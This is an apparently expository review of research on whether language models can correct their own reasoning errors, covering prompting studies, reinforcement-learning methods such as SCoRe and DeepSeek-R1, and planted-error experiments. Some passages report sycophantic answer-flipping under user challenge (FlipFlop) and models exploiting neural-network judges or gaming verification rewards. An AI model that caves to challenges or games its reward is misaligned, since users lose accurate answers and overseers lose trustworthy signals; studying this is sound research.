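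On HotpotQA, with only 100 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 26% to 25% and GPT-4's from 49% to 43% over two rounds. No model ended above its starting accuracy on any set, but the evidence of harm is less consistent. GPT-4 Turbo lost three maths answers and two commonsense answers out of 200, which could easily be chance. GPT-4's loss of 13 maths answers is harder to dismiss, and the large drops for GPT-3.5 Turbo on commonsense questions and for Llama 2 on both sets are beyond doubt.

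The net losses set a minimum for the false-revision rate, because each wrong answer a model fixed must have been offset by an additional correct answer it made wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed at least half of its correct commonsense answers to wrong ones in the first round. Llama 2 did the same with at least 30% of its correct maths answers, and GPT-4 with at least 4%, a damaging rate for a model with only nine wrong answers to fix.

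GPT-3.5 Turbo changed about a quarter of its maths answers over two rounds of self-correction, but its accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points. Huang and colleagues report that it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

The review prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In one example, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the model has to work out what he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. On review, it multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15, the number of four-packs, instead of by 30 days, and changed its answer to $37.50.

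Prompts that left open whether the answer was right produced no gain either. Huang and colleagues tried three such prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, and after one round its maths accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88%, 90% or 91%, depending on the prompt. Llama 2's accuracy fell much further, from 62% to between 43.5% and 58%. They conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suggest that a model's first answer is its best response to the question, so a request for criticism makes it more likely to change that answer without adding any information about the problem.

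*The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives another reason to doubt small gains or losses from self-correction. The grading program has to extract the final answer from the model's text, and may fail if the answer is badly formatted. A second attempt that changes only the format can therefore be counted as correcting a wrong answer or spoiling a right one. *The Calibration Floor* argues that these formatting effects account for most of the apparent effect of self-correction, and that capable models gain or lose almost nothing from changes in content. Huang and colleagues had added format instructions to their prompts to make grading more precise, but a change of two or three answers in 200 is still weak evidence about reasoning.

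### Why earlier results looked better

Two of the earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, relied on the answer key. The test program compared each answer with the key and stopped the revision once the model was right. This makes the false-revision rate zero, because the model never revises a correct answer. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the maths problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on the commonsense questions.

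The second gain means that the model repaired 57% of its wrong answers within two rounds, which is only slightly better than chance. Guessing at random among the four remaining options, without repeating any, would repair 50% in two rounds. GPT-4 repaired only 19% of its wrong commonsense answers in the same setup, largely because it tended to stick with its first choice.

Other positive results depended on a weak comparison, between a method that generates several responses and a single answer. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate the maths problems for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and raised accuracy from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent answers gave 88.2%, so debate helped, but voting made better use of the same number of responses.

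In one test of a method called Self-Refine, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt was flawed because it did not make clear that every word had to appear. At the feedback step, the model was asked which words were missing. With these prompts, revision by GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt used 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered that share to 75.1%.

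In their 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found flaws in tests of self-correction across the field. They call a test unrealistic if it uses information unavailable in practice, such as the correct answer, and unfair if it starts from a worse answer than the model could have given. Setting such tests aside, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables a model to correct itself on general tasks. Correction did work with reliable external feedback, such as the results of running code, and after fine-tuning on large amounts of data. It also worked on a few tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, for example because they split into parts that the model can check one at a time.

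The hope behind self-correction is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is producing good feedback, which implies that a model would do much better if it were told accurately what is wrong. Another group had directly tested part of that claim a year earlier.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, with each step typically one sentence long. For four of the puzzles, people with no special expertise marked the first wrong step in each chain or reported that there was none, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. A program marked the chains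 for the fifth puzzle, which involves closing nested brackets.

Tyen and colleagues asked five models to find the first wrong step in chains of reasoning written by PaLM 2. GPT-4 did best, but it was right for only 53% of chains, even when asked about each step separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo never exceeded 15%. The test therefore measured how well most of the models could check another model's work, rather than their own.

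More thorough checking brought more false alarms. On bracket puzzles without any mistake, GPT-4 correctly reported none in 98% of chains when it judged the whole chain at once. This fell to 79% when it gave a yes or no for each step, and to 14% when it reasoned about each step before judging it. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra check is another chance to find a mistake that isn't there. If so, the checker's false alarms compound over a chain just as errors do in LeCun's argument. The bracket chains average about 25 steps, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would give roughly the 79%, and 8% would give roughly the 14%. These rates are rough because the samples of mistake-free chains were small.

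To test repair, Tyen and colleagues cut each of PaLM 2's reasoning chains just before its first mistake. They had the model rewrite that step, up to eight times, until it produced a different one, and then complete the chain. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong final answers, depending on the puzzle. Cutting the chains at a random step corrected 5% to 22%, so knowing the location of the mistake helped.

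Even when the exact location of the mistake was known, most of the wrong chains in every puzzle ended in a wrong answer. PaLM 2 also had no information about what the mistake was, or even that it had made one. It retried from the right starting point, which is closer to resampling from a good checkpoint than to diagnosing a fault.

Backtracking to a real mistake can also do harm, because some chains of reasoning reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and rewriting that step sometimes loses the answer. On a puzzle about tracking objects as they change places, Tyen and colleagues calculate that backtracking would raise accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%. In their simulations, backtracking was worthwhile on most puzzles if the checker found the right step about 60% to 70% of the time. They trained a small classifier to find mistakes, testing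 it each time on a kind of puzzle it had not seen. It beat PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles, but its accuracy never exceeded 38%.

Reasoning models do much better on the same test. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) asked a range of newer models to find the first mistake in these chains. The table compares OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 scores they quote match those Tyen and colleagues got by showing it a whole chain at once. Tyen and colleagues also tried two other ways of asking, so the table includes GPT-4's best score from any of the three.

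| Puzzle | Average steps per chain | GPT-4, whole chain at once | GPT-4, best of three prompts | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 17.1% | 44.3% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 40.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 35.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results overstates GPT-4's accuracy, but the comparison still shows that much of the apparent progress on object tracking could come from checking one step at a time, which a reasoning model can do without being asked. The gains on arithmetic and brackets are too large to explain that way. Word sorting remains difficult, and o3 misses the first mistake in more than a third of the word-sorting chains.

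Training a model to reason does not improve every kind of checking. von Recum and colleagues tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, one that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. The reasoning version scored 51% on word sorting and the other scored 3%, but their scores on arithmetic and object tracking were within a percentage point. Another reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, scored only 25% on logical deduction, well below GPT-4.

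These scores are also a poor measure of false alarms. Only six of the 300 logical-deduction chains contain no mistake, so a model that wrongly found a mistake in all six would lose just two percentage points. Such errors would do more harm in ordinary use, where most steps are correct.

### Giving way to a challenge

A model can also abandon a correct answer because somebody questions it. In the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell for all ten, by an average of 17 percentage points.

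The challenges contained no information about the question, but their wording mattered a lot. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered the models' accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. Claiming that a teacher had called the answer wrong lowered it by about as much as the second challenge. Laban and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. They fine-tuned one small model on artificial conversations of this kind and reduced its loss of accuracy by 60%, which suggests that training accounts for much of the behaviour.

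The models had some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, since every one of them changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.9. But because about 88% of its initial answers were right, it needed a ratio of at least 7.6 to keep its accuracy from falling.

### Whether stronger models repair fewer of their errors

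*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that the most accurate of three models repaired the smallest share of its own errors. Yin Li of the University of Birmingham gave the models the same 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked each to check the answers it had got wrong. DeepSeek's chat model got 94% of the problems right and repaired 16.7% of its errors. Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and repaired 29.1% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 Turbo got 66% right and repaired 26.8%.

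The figure for DeepSeek rests on very few cases. Its accuracy was 94%, so it made only 30 errors, of which it corrected five. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 45 of 168. Three more corrections would have given DeepSeek about the same rate as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek, 6% to 35%, contains the entire interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20% to 34%.

A larger sample would not show which model corrects itself better, because the models were correcting errors on different problems. The 30 that DeepSeek got wrong are probably among the hardest of the 500, while GPT-3.5's 168 must include many easier ones. If GPT-3.5 also missed all 30 of DeepSeek's problems, and repaired 10% of its errors on those and 30% on the rest, its overall rate would be about 26%. That is higher than DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek would be the better corrector on the problems both got wrong. Mistakes in the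 answer key would distort the comparison further. Five faulty entries, which DeepSeek could not fix by reasoning correctly, would make up a sixth of its apparent errors.

Still, the pattern is probably real. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, the share of wrong answers repaired fell steadily from 45% to 8% as starting accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. Li attributes the pattern to stronger models making deeper errors, since most of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation and most of DeepSeek's were not. But the models themselves classified the errors, with no human check, and such models were bad at finding errors in Tyen and colleagues' test. The simpler explanation is that a stronger model has already solved the easy problems, so only the hard ones are left to repair. Neither explanation implies that a stronger model would find a given error harder to repair.

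Some of Li's other results suggest that apparent correction may just be a second attempt. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong but repaired 29% of them, while GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and repaired 27%. Giving the models their own hints about where the error lay lowered the repair rate for both. According to the abstract, hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with them and five without. Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many right ones the same prompts would have spoiled. The answer key protected right answers in the same way in RCI and Reflexion.

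### Revision within a chain

Huang and colleagues asked models to review their finished answers. If a model made a mistake in its first chain of thought and corrected it two lines later, that correction was already included in its starting accuracy. The results therefore show that the review did not improve accuracy, but not how much the models had corrected before giving their first answer. FlipFlop provides even less evidence about correction within a chain of thought, because half of the models' first answers were no longer than ten words.

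The request for a review may itself cause some of the damage. It can imply that something is wrong, and the large effect of wording in both experiments suggests that models respond to that implication. A model that stops mid-calculation to check a line has been given no such hint, and it can check the line soon after writing it, without reopening the whole solution.

Tyen and colleagues' chains show that a model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer. Among the chains with right answers, at least 39 of 45 for logical deduction and at least 146 of 482 for the bracket task contain a wrong step. But only the first mistake in each chain was marked, so the marks don't show why the answer was still right. PaLM 2 may have corrected some of these mistakes later, while others may have been irrelevant to the answer or cancelled out.

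The failure to find mistakes is harder to dismiss, because a model must recognise a wrong step to backtrack to the right place, whether or not anyone has asked it to check. This was good reason to expect that GPT-4 and its contemporaries would also catch few mistakes within a chain, at least for mistakes they could not spot when asked about them directly. Much of that reason no longer holds for newer models, given o3's later scores, though o3 was tested on another model's chains and the scores do not measure repair.

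*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, still accepts the 2023 finding that intrinsic self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning. The finding fairly describes what happens when an ordinary model is prompted to review a finished answer. It is weaker evidence about models that learn through reinforcement learning to check and backtrack as they write, because the experiments behind it included no such models.

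## How reinforcement learning teaches a model to check and backtrack

A language model that learns only by imitating human text gets little practice at recovering from mistakes, because people rarely publish their false starts.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions does little to change this. It raises the probability of each token in a solution, given the tokens before it. If the solution contains no mistakes, the training never directly adjusts what the model does after making a mistake.

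An obvious remedy is to leave the mistakes in the training data. Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026), in *Project Aletheia*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 496 solutions to logic puzzles, including wrong guesses and their repairs. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Qwen model on the full text and another on the same text with the mistakes and repairs removed. On 40 new puzzles, the first copy backtracked twice and the second never did. This is weak evidence, because if the two copies were equally likely to backtrack, both cases would still come from the first copy about a quarter of the time. An answer also counted as backtracking only if it contained a special conflict marker, which the second copy had never seen in training.

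### Rewarding the final answer

Reinforcement learning replaces the worked solutions with the model's own attempts, mistakes included. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same problem several times and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of an attempt is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

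Training then makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this roughly amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own successes while pushing it away from its failures.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and gets an early step wrong in half of them. In 10 of those 50 it notices and repairs the mistake, and in the other 40 it carries on to a wrong answer. The average reward is 0.6, so each success scores 0.4 above average and each failure 0.6 below. (Dividing by the standard deviation would scale all the scores equally.)

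| What the model did | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts that failed | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the early step right | 50 | 0 | +20 |
| Got the early step wrong | 10 | 40 | −20 |
| Repaired the mistake | 10 | 0 | +4 |
| Carried on after the mistake | 0 | 40 | −24 |

Every token in a successful attempt gets the same reward, so the ten repaired attempts also reinforce the mistake to some extent, but the 40 failures outweigh this effect. Training therefore lowers the error rate and raises the catch rate together, although nobody has labelled any step as a mistake or a repair. It also lowers the false-revision rate, since an attempt that spoils a correct step usually fails.

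Training discourages mistakes less as the model gets better at repairing them. If the model repaired 45 of its 50 mistakes, the credit for getting the early step wrong would be only −2.5. If it repaired all 50, every attempt would succeed, and training would not favor a clean chain over a repaired one unless long chains were penalized. If a model never attempts a repair, there are no repairs for the reward to strengthen.

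### Training a second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, September 2024) reported the first clear gains in intrinsic self-correction from reinforcement learning. In its method, SCoRe, as in the earlier prompting experiments, the model reviews a finished answer without being told whether the answer is right.

Researchers at Google DeepMind first tried supervised fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own, which had changed during training. Similarly, in a programming test, a model fine-tuned this way repaired another model's faulty programs almost as well as one trained with SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method, but lost accuracy when it revised its own.

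Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer solved that problem, because the model trained on its current mistakes. But the model learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it unchanged. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as learning to correct, and it seems to be easier to learn.

SCoRe has two stages to prevent this. The first rewards the second answer while penalizing any drift of the first answer away from what the original model would have written. Since the model can't improve its first answer, it can earn more only by learning to revise. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the change between them,

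bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer),

where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns extra reward, and spoiling a right one costs extra.

The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition maths problems from the MATH set and for Gemini 1.0 Pro on the HumanEval programming test. All figures are percentages of the problems in each test.

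| Test and model | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, fine-tuned on answer pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, fine-tuned on answer pairs | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
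| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer correct answers. The original model fixed 23 answers and spoiled 79, while the SCoRe model fixed 29 and spoiled 7. The false-revision rate, the share of correct answers spoiled, fell from 30% to 2.3%. The catch rate, the share of wrong answers fixed, rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. Under Yang and colleagues' formula for repeated revision, these changes raise the limit on accuracy from 24% to 86%. This increase is a projection, since Kumar and colleagues trained the model for a single round of revision and warn that later rounds may work less well. On HumanEval, the larger change was in repair, with nearly twice as many programs fixed.

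Revising answers improved accuracy more than sampling additional independent ones. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, while a vote over 16 answers and their 16 revisions raised it by 10.5. Many earlier studies lacked this comparison at equal compute. When reinforcement learning trained only the first answer, first-attempt accuracy reached 61.8%, the highest of all, but asking the model to revise lowered it to 59.4%. The training had made the model better at solving problems but had not made it good at reviewing finished solutions.

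### Reflection inside the chain of thought

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in the same month. The company said o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to recognise and correct mistakes in its chain of thought before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method or show users the full chains, so outsiders could not check how the behaviour arose.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave much more detail in January 2025, when it described a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using GRPO with 16 attempts per question and no worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format. DeepSeek-AI scored the attempts with simple rules or test programs because it had found that models learn to exploit a neural network used as a judge.

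Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it increasingly reconsidered earlier work and tried alternatives. DeepSeek-AI highlights an "aha moment" in training, when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis of the finished R1 model, also finds that R1 often uses phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" when it reconsiders.

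The best-known example is weak evidence of repair, because the published excerpt shows the model checking its work but not catching an error. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model stops to announce an "aha moment" and starts again. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, and the model resumes by squaring the same equation in the same way. The excerpt omits some of the lines between the two attempts and the rest of the solution.

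Part of the gain may also come from a higher token limit. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. A higher limit gives the model more tokens to correct its mistakes, so accuracy can rise even if the model notices them no more often than before.

### Habits the base model already has

DeepSeek-AI describes reflection as developing naturally during training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found that whether reflection develops depends heavily on the starting model. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models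 began with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

Before any of this training, Qwen checked its work and abandoned failing approaches far more often than Llama did. To test whether this mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning it instead on meaningless filler of the same length left it at about 30% to 35%, so the extra tokens alone did not help.

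Llama seems to have needed examples of how to check and backtrack before the reward could strengthen these habits wherever they led to success. Examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. Claude's examples also showed how to set subgoals and work backwards from the target. When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and reduced the other two.

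The study tested two small models on one game, in which backtracking is often ordinary search, so it doesn't show that Llama learned to catch false statements. Late in training, Qwen stopped labeling its checks and tried one combination after another, so counting phrases such as "let's verify" would have missed some of its checking.

If the finding carries over to larger models, the reflection in R1-Zero was probably already present in its base model at a low rate. To teach the four habits before reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues selected and rewrote mathematical web pages to emphasize them. After further training on these pages, Llama matched Qwen's improvement during reinforcement learning. This partly answers Razied's doubt that anyone could assemble enough examples of mistakes followed by corrections. A modest number may be enough, because the model then generates its own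 during reinforcement learning.

### A theorem about learning to backtrack

Wei and Kim prove in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (ICML 2026) that training on perfect solutions can leave a model unable to backtrack efficiently. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning.

Wei and Kim's model has to find a target in a maze. From the start, a path leads to a junction with W corridors, one of which ends at the target. Each corridor passes through K "diamonds", in which L parallel paths join two points, and a single path connects each diamond to the next. The model is a table of probabilities for its next move, which depend only on the path it has just crossed and in which direction. It has no information about which corridor leads to the target. Wei and Kim assume that pretraining has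 taught it the map, so that at each point it is equally likely to take any available path, including the one it came from.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model only on the shortest routes from the start to the end of a corridor. Every move in these examples goes forward, so the model learns to keep going forward with near certainty, and the probabilities of moves back towards the junction do not change.

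This makes a wrong corridor very hard to leave. The model walks to the end and turns round. After it crosses back over a diamond, one path leads on towards the junction and L paths lead back into the diamond, so it continues the retreat with probability 1/(L + 1). If it takes any of the others, it is facing forward again and, because of its training, goes all the way back to the dead end. The recursion in the paper's proof implies that each extra diamond multiplies the time needed to escape by about (L + 1)²/L, which is close to L when L is large. With three diamonds of five paths each, getting from a dead end back to the junction takes 1,580 moves on average, compared with seven by the direct route.

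In the reinforcement-learning version, the model wanders until it reaches the target, and its reward is 1 minus a penalty for each move. Every attempt continues until it succeeds, so the reward for the outcome is always the same, and all of the training signal comes from the penalty. The check on the target only determines when the attempt ends. Wei and Kim expect that a time limit would work in place of the penalty.

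The penalty does not encourage backtracking everywhere at first. An untrained model halfway down a corridor may be facing the junction because it met a dead end, or because it turned round for no reason on the way to the target. In the second case it should turn round again, so early training may discourage backtracking in the middle of corridors. Training also teaches the model not to turn round needlessly. Once it has learned this, a model facing the junction has nearly always met a dead end, and the penalty favours backtracking all the way to the junction.

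After this training, the expected time to find a target grows in proportion to WK. For the model trained on shortest routes, it grows like WL^K, according to Wei and Kim. In their experiment with 15 corridors, 15 diamonds per corridor and five paths per diamond, the expected time after this training settled at 900 moves. By the same recursion as before, the model trained on shortest routes would need about 31 trillion moves to leave a single wrong corridor.

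Wei and Kim also prove that supervised fine-tuning works well when the examples come from the reinforcement-trained model, a method called distillation. That model's routes include wrong corridors and direct retreats from them, and a base model that learns from these routes also has a search time that grows only in proportion to WK. The training examples need to contain dead ends and the way out, and reinforcement learning is one way to produce them. An outside program that stops the model from repeating a move in the same direction also removes most of the difference in search time, leaving the model trained on shortest routes slower by a factor of about L.

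The maze leaves out much of what makes correction difficult for a real reasoning model. Dead ends are obvious, so the model never has to detect an error, and the check on the target prevents it from stopping at a wrong answer. It can always walk back, so no wrong turn is permanent. The model also has no information about which corridor to choose, so entering the wrong one isn't strictly a mistake. The proof treats the model as a table of one-move probabilities, but a language model can use its whole context and might learn something about backtracking from other training data. The theorem shows why perfect examples may fail to teach a search strategy, but it doesn't estimate how often a trained language model will notice a false statement in its own reasoning.

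### More backtracking or better-placed backtracking

Reinforcement learning does not always make a model backtrack more. Woodward and colleagues found no increase in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They trained it on problems in quantum field theory, rewarding only correct answers, then collected 100 attempts at each of 80 test problems. They counted backtracks by searching the text for 13 kinds of explicitly corrective phrase, such as "I made a mistake". They also fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on correct solutions from a larger reasoning model.

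| Model | Accuracy | Backtracks per attempt | In correct attempts | In incorrect attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 39.4% | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.1% | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58.4% | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |

Woodward and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning led the model to backtrack more on problems it could solve and reduced futile loops on the others. This is plausible, but some of the shift would have appeared even if the model had not changed how it backtracks. Training turned about 15% of all attempts from failures into successes. If these attempts had 31 backtracks each, as a typical failure does, counting them as correct would raise the average for correct attempts from 12.9 to about 18. That increase would account for two-thirds of the observed rise. Comparing successful attempts at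 the same problem before and after training would be a better test.

The supervised model had the highest accuracy on these problems while backtracking the least, so the amount of backtracking is a poor guide to how well a model reasons. The reinforcement-trained model did better on problems adapted from textbooks and research papers, which differed more from the training set. On the problems from research papers, for example, it scored 25.0%, compared with 19.5% for the supervised model. The study can't show whether backtracking was responsible for the higher scores.

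An analysis of failed attempts suggests that part of the improvement also came from a drop in factual errors, such as misremembered physics. On the 20 problems where reinforcement learning helped most, these errors fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per failed attempt, while mathematical and logical errors stayed about as frequent. The researchers had a language model remove abandoned lines of reasoning before classifying the errors, so the figures cover only errors that were left uncorrected. The trained model may have made fewer factual errors or corrected more of them.

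### Changing an answer without words

A model can also revise its answer without writing anything down. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same block of layers before producing a word. The model can turn that state into an answer after any pass, so Cui and Ye could track its preferred answer over 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions.

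A case counted as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes and a different option later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. When asked what starfish are, for example, the model first favoured "fish", then switched to "echinoderm". Of the wrong options it abandoned, 72% were the ones closest in meaning to the question. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so a model can develop this kind of revision without it.

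Cases with backtracking had 34% higher accuracy than the rest, and Cui and Ye infer that backtracking made the model more accurate. The comparison does not establish this, because the two groups contain different questions. The model may backtrack mostly on questions where it has learned the right answer but one wrong option is also plausible. On questions where it has learned nothing useful, it may pick a wrong option and keep it. The backtracking cases would then have higher accuracy even if backtracking contributed nothing to the difference.

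In the physics results, incorrect attempts contained more backtracks than correct ones, 31.4 against 12.9 before training. This difference does not show that backtracking caused the failures, because hard problems produce both more backtracking and more wrong answers. Measuring the effect of backtracking requires comparing runs on the same questions, for instance by preventing the model from switching in some runs and allowing it in others.

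Comparing a model's answers before and after each backtrack would also help measure the false-revision rate, which is how often the model abandons a right answer, but Cui and Ye report only part of the data needed. The new answer was right in 52% of backtracks. Their breakdown of the abandoned answers lists only wrong options, which add up to 100%. Either the model never abandoned a right answer or the breakdown omits those cases, so the false-revision rate is unknown.

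### Solving problems without judging the solutions

A model rewarded for final answers never has to say whether a particular solution is right. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) observes that even advanced reasoning models can produce good solutions but often struggle to judge their own without an answer key. The team's own model has 560 billion parameters, so this weakness is not limited to small models. Kumar and colleagues' experiment with training only the first answer had given similar evidence.

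LongCat's developers responded by training the model to judge solutions as well as produce them. When its progress stalled during reinforcement learning, they started a verification phase that rewarded the model for correctly judging its own recent attempts. They concentrated this phase on difficult cases, because judging is usually easier than solving and earns reward more readily. They also made the influence of the verification reward depend on the quality of the solution being judged. Otherwise, the model might earn reward by writing solutions that are easy to judge, including obviously bad ones.

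The LongCat team reports that this made training converge faster and improved the model's solutions, but gives no figures for the gain or for how well the model judged its own work before and after.

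## How often reasoning models recover from a wrong step

Rewarding a model for recovering from mistakes during training doesn't show how many mistakes it repairs afterward. To measure that, researchers need to know where a mistake is and see what the model does next. In a planted-error experiment, they insert a mistake into a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and check whether it still reaches the right answer. Large reasoning models nearly always do. They seem to repair far fewer of their own mistakes, though the evidence on those comes mostly from finished answers.

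### Errors planted in a model's own chain

von Recum and colleagues, whose error-finding scores appeared earlier, planted errors in chains from nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic puzzles, all of which every model had already solved. They cut each correct chain about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, changed the text at that point, and had the same model continue it eight times. A step here is roughly a paragraph of reasoning.

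The researchers tried seven kinds of change to a model's chain of thought. In two harmless ones, another model added a correct step or reworded the whole chain so far. Two others added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The last three added misleading text: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic.

A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. By this measure, most models recovered on nearly every problem, whatever the change, and the larger ones came close to 100%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worst throughout. In one typical recovery, after a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem.

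The majority measure overstates how often a fairly reliable model recovers. A model that recovered in 90% of attempts on every problem would score 99.5%, and one that recovered in 80% would score 94%.

Early changes did more damage than late ones. This may be partly because the model has often written down its answer before a late change is made. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *First Try Matters* that reasoning models typically state a first answer with 17% to 48% of their tokens still to come. A model may therefore not need to repair an error planted 90% of the way through, because it can ignore the error and report the answer it already has.

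Von Recum and colleagues tested whether recovery depends on the chain or on the model that continues it. They changed the chain 30% of the way through, then had a different model continue it. The table gives the share of problems on which the second model was robust.

| Model that continued the chain | Chain begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Chain begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Chain begun by QwQ-32B |
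|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

The model that continues a chain matters far more than the one that started it. QwQ-32B reached the correct answer from almost all of the smallest model's chains, while the smallest model scored only two points higher when it continued QwQ-32B's better openings. The 65% figure doesn't measure how often the smallest model repairs errors, because many of its failures probably had little to do with a planted error. Scores were broadly similar after harmless and misleading changes, and a small model may well fail on a problem it has solved before.

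### Five wrong steps in a row

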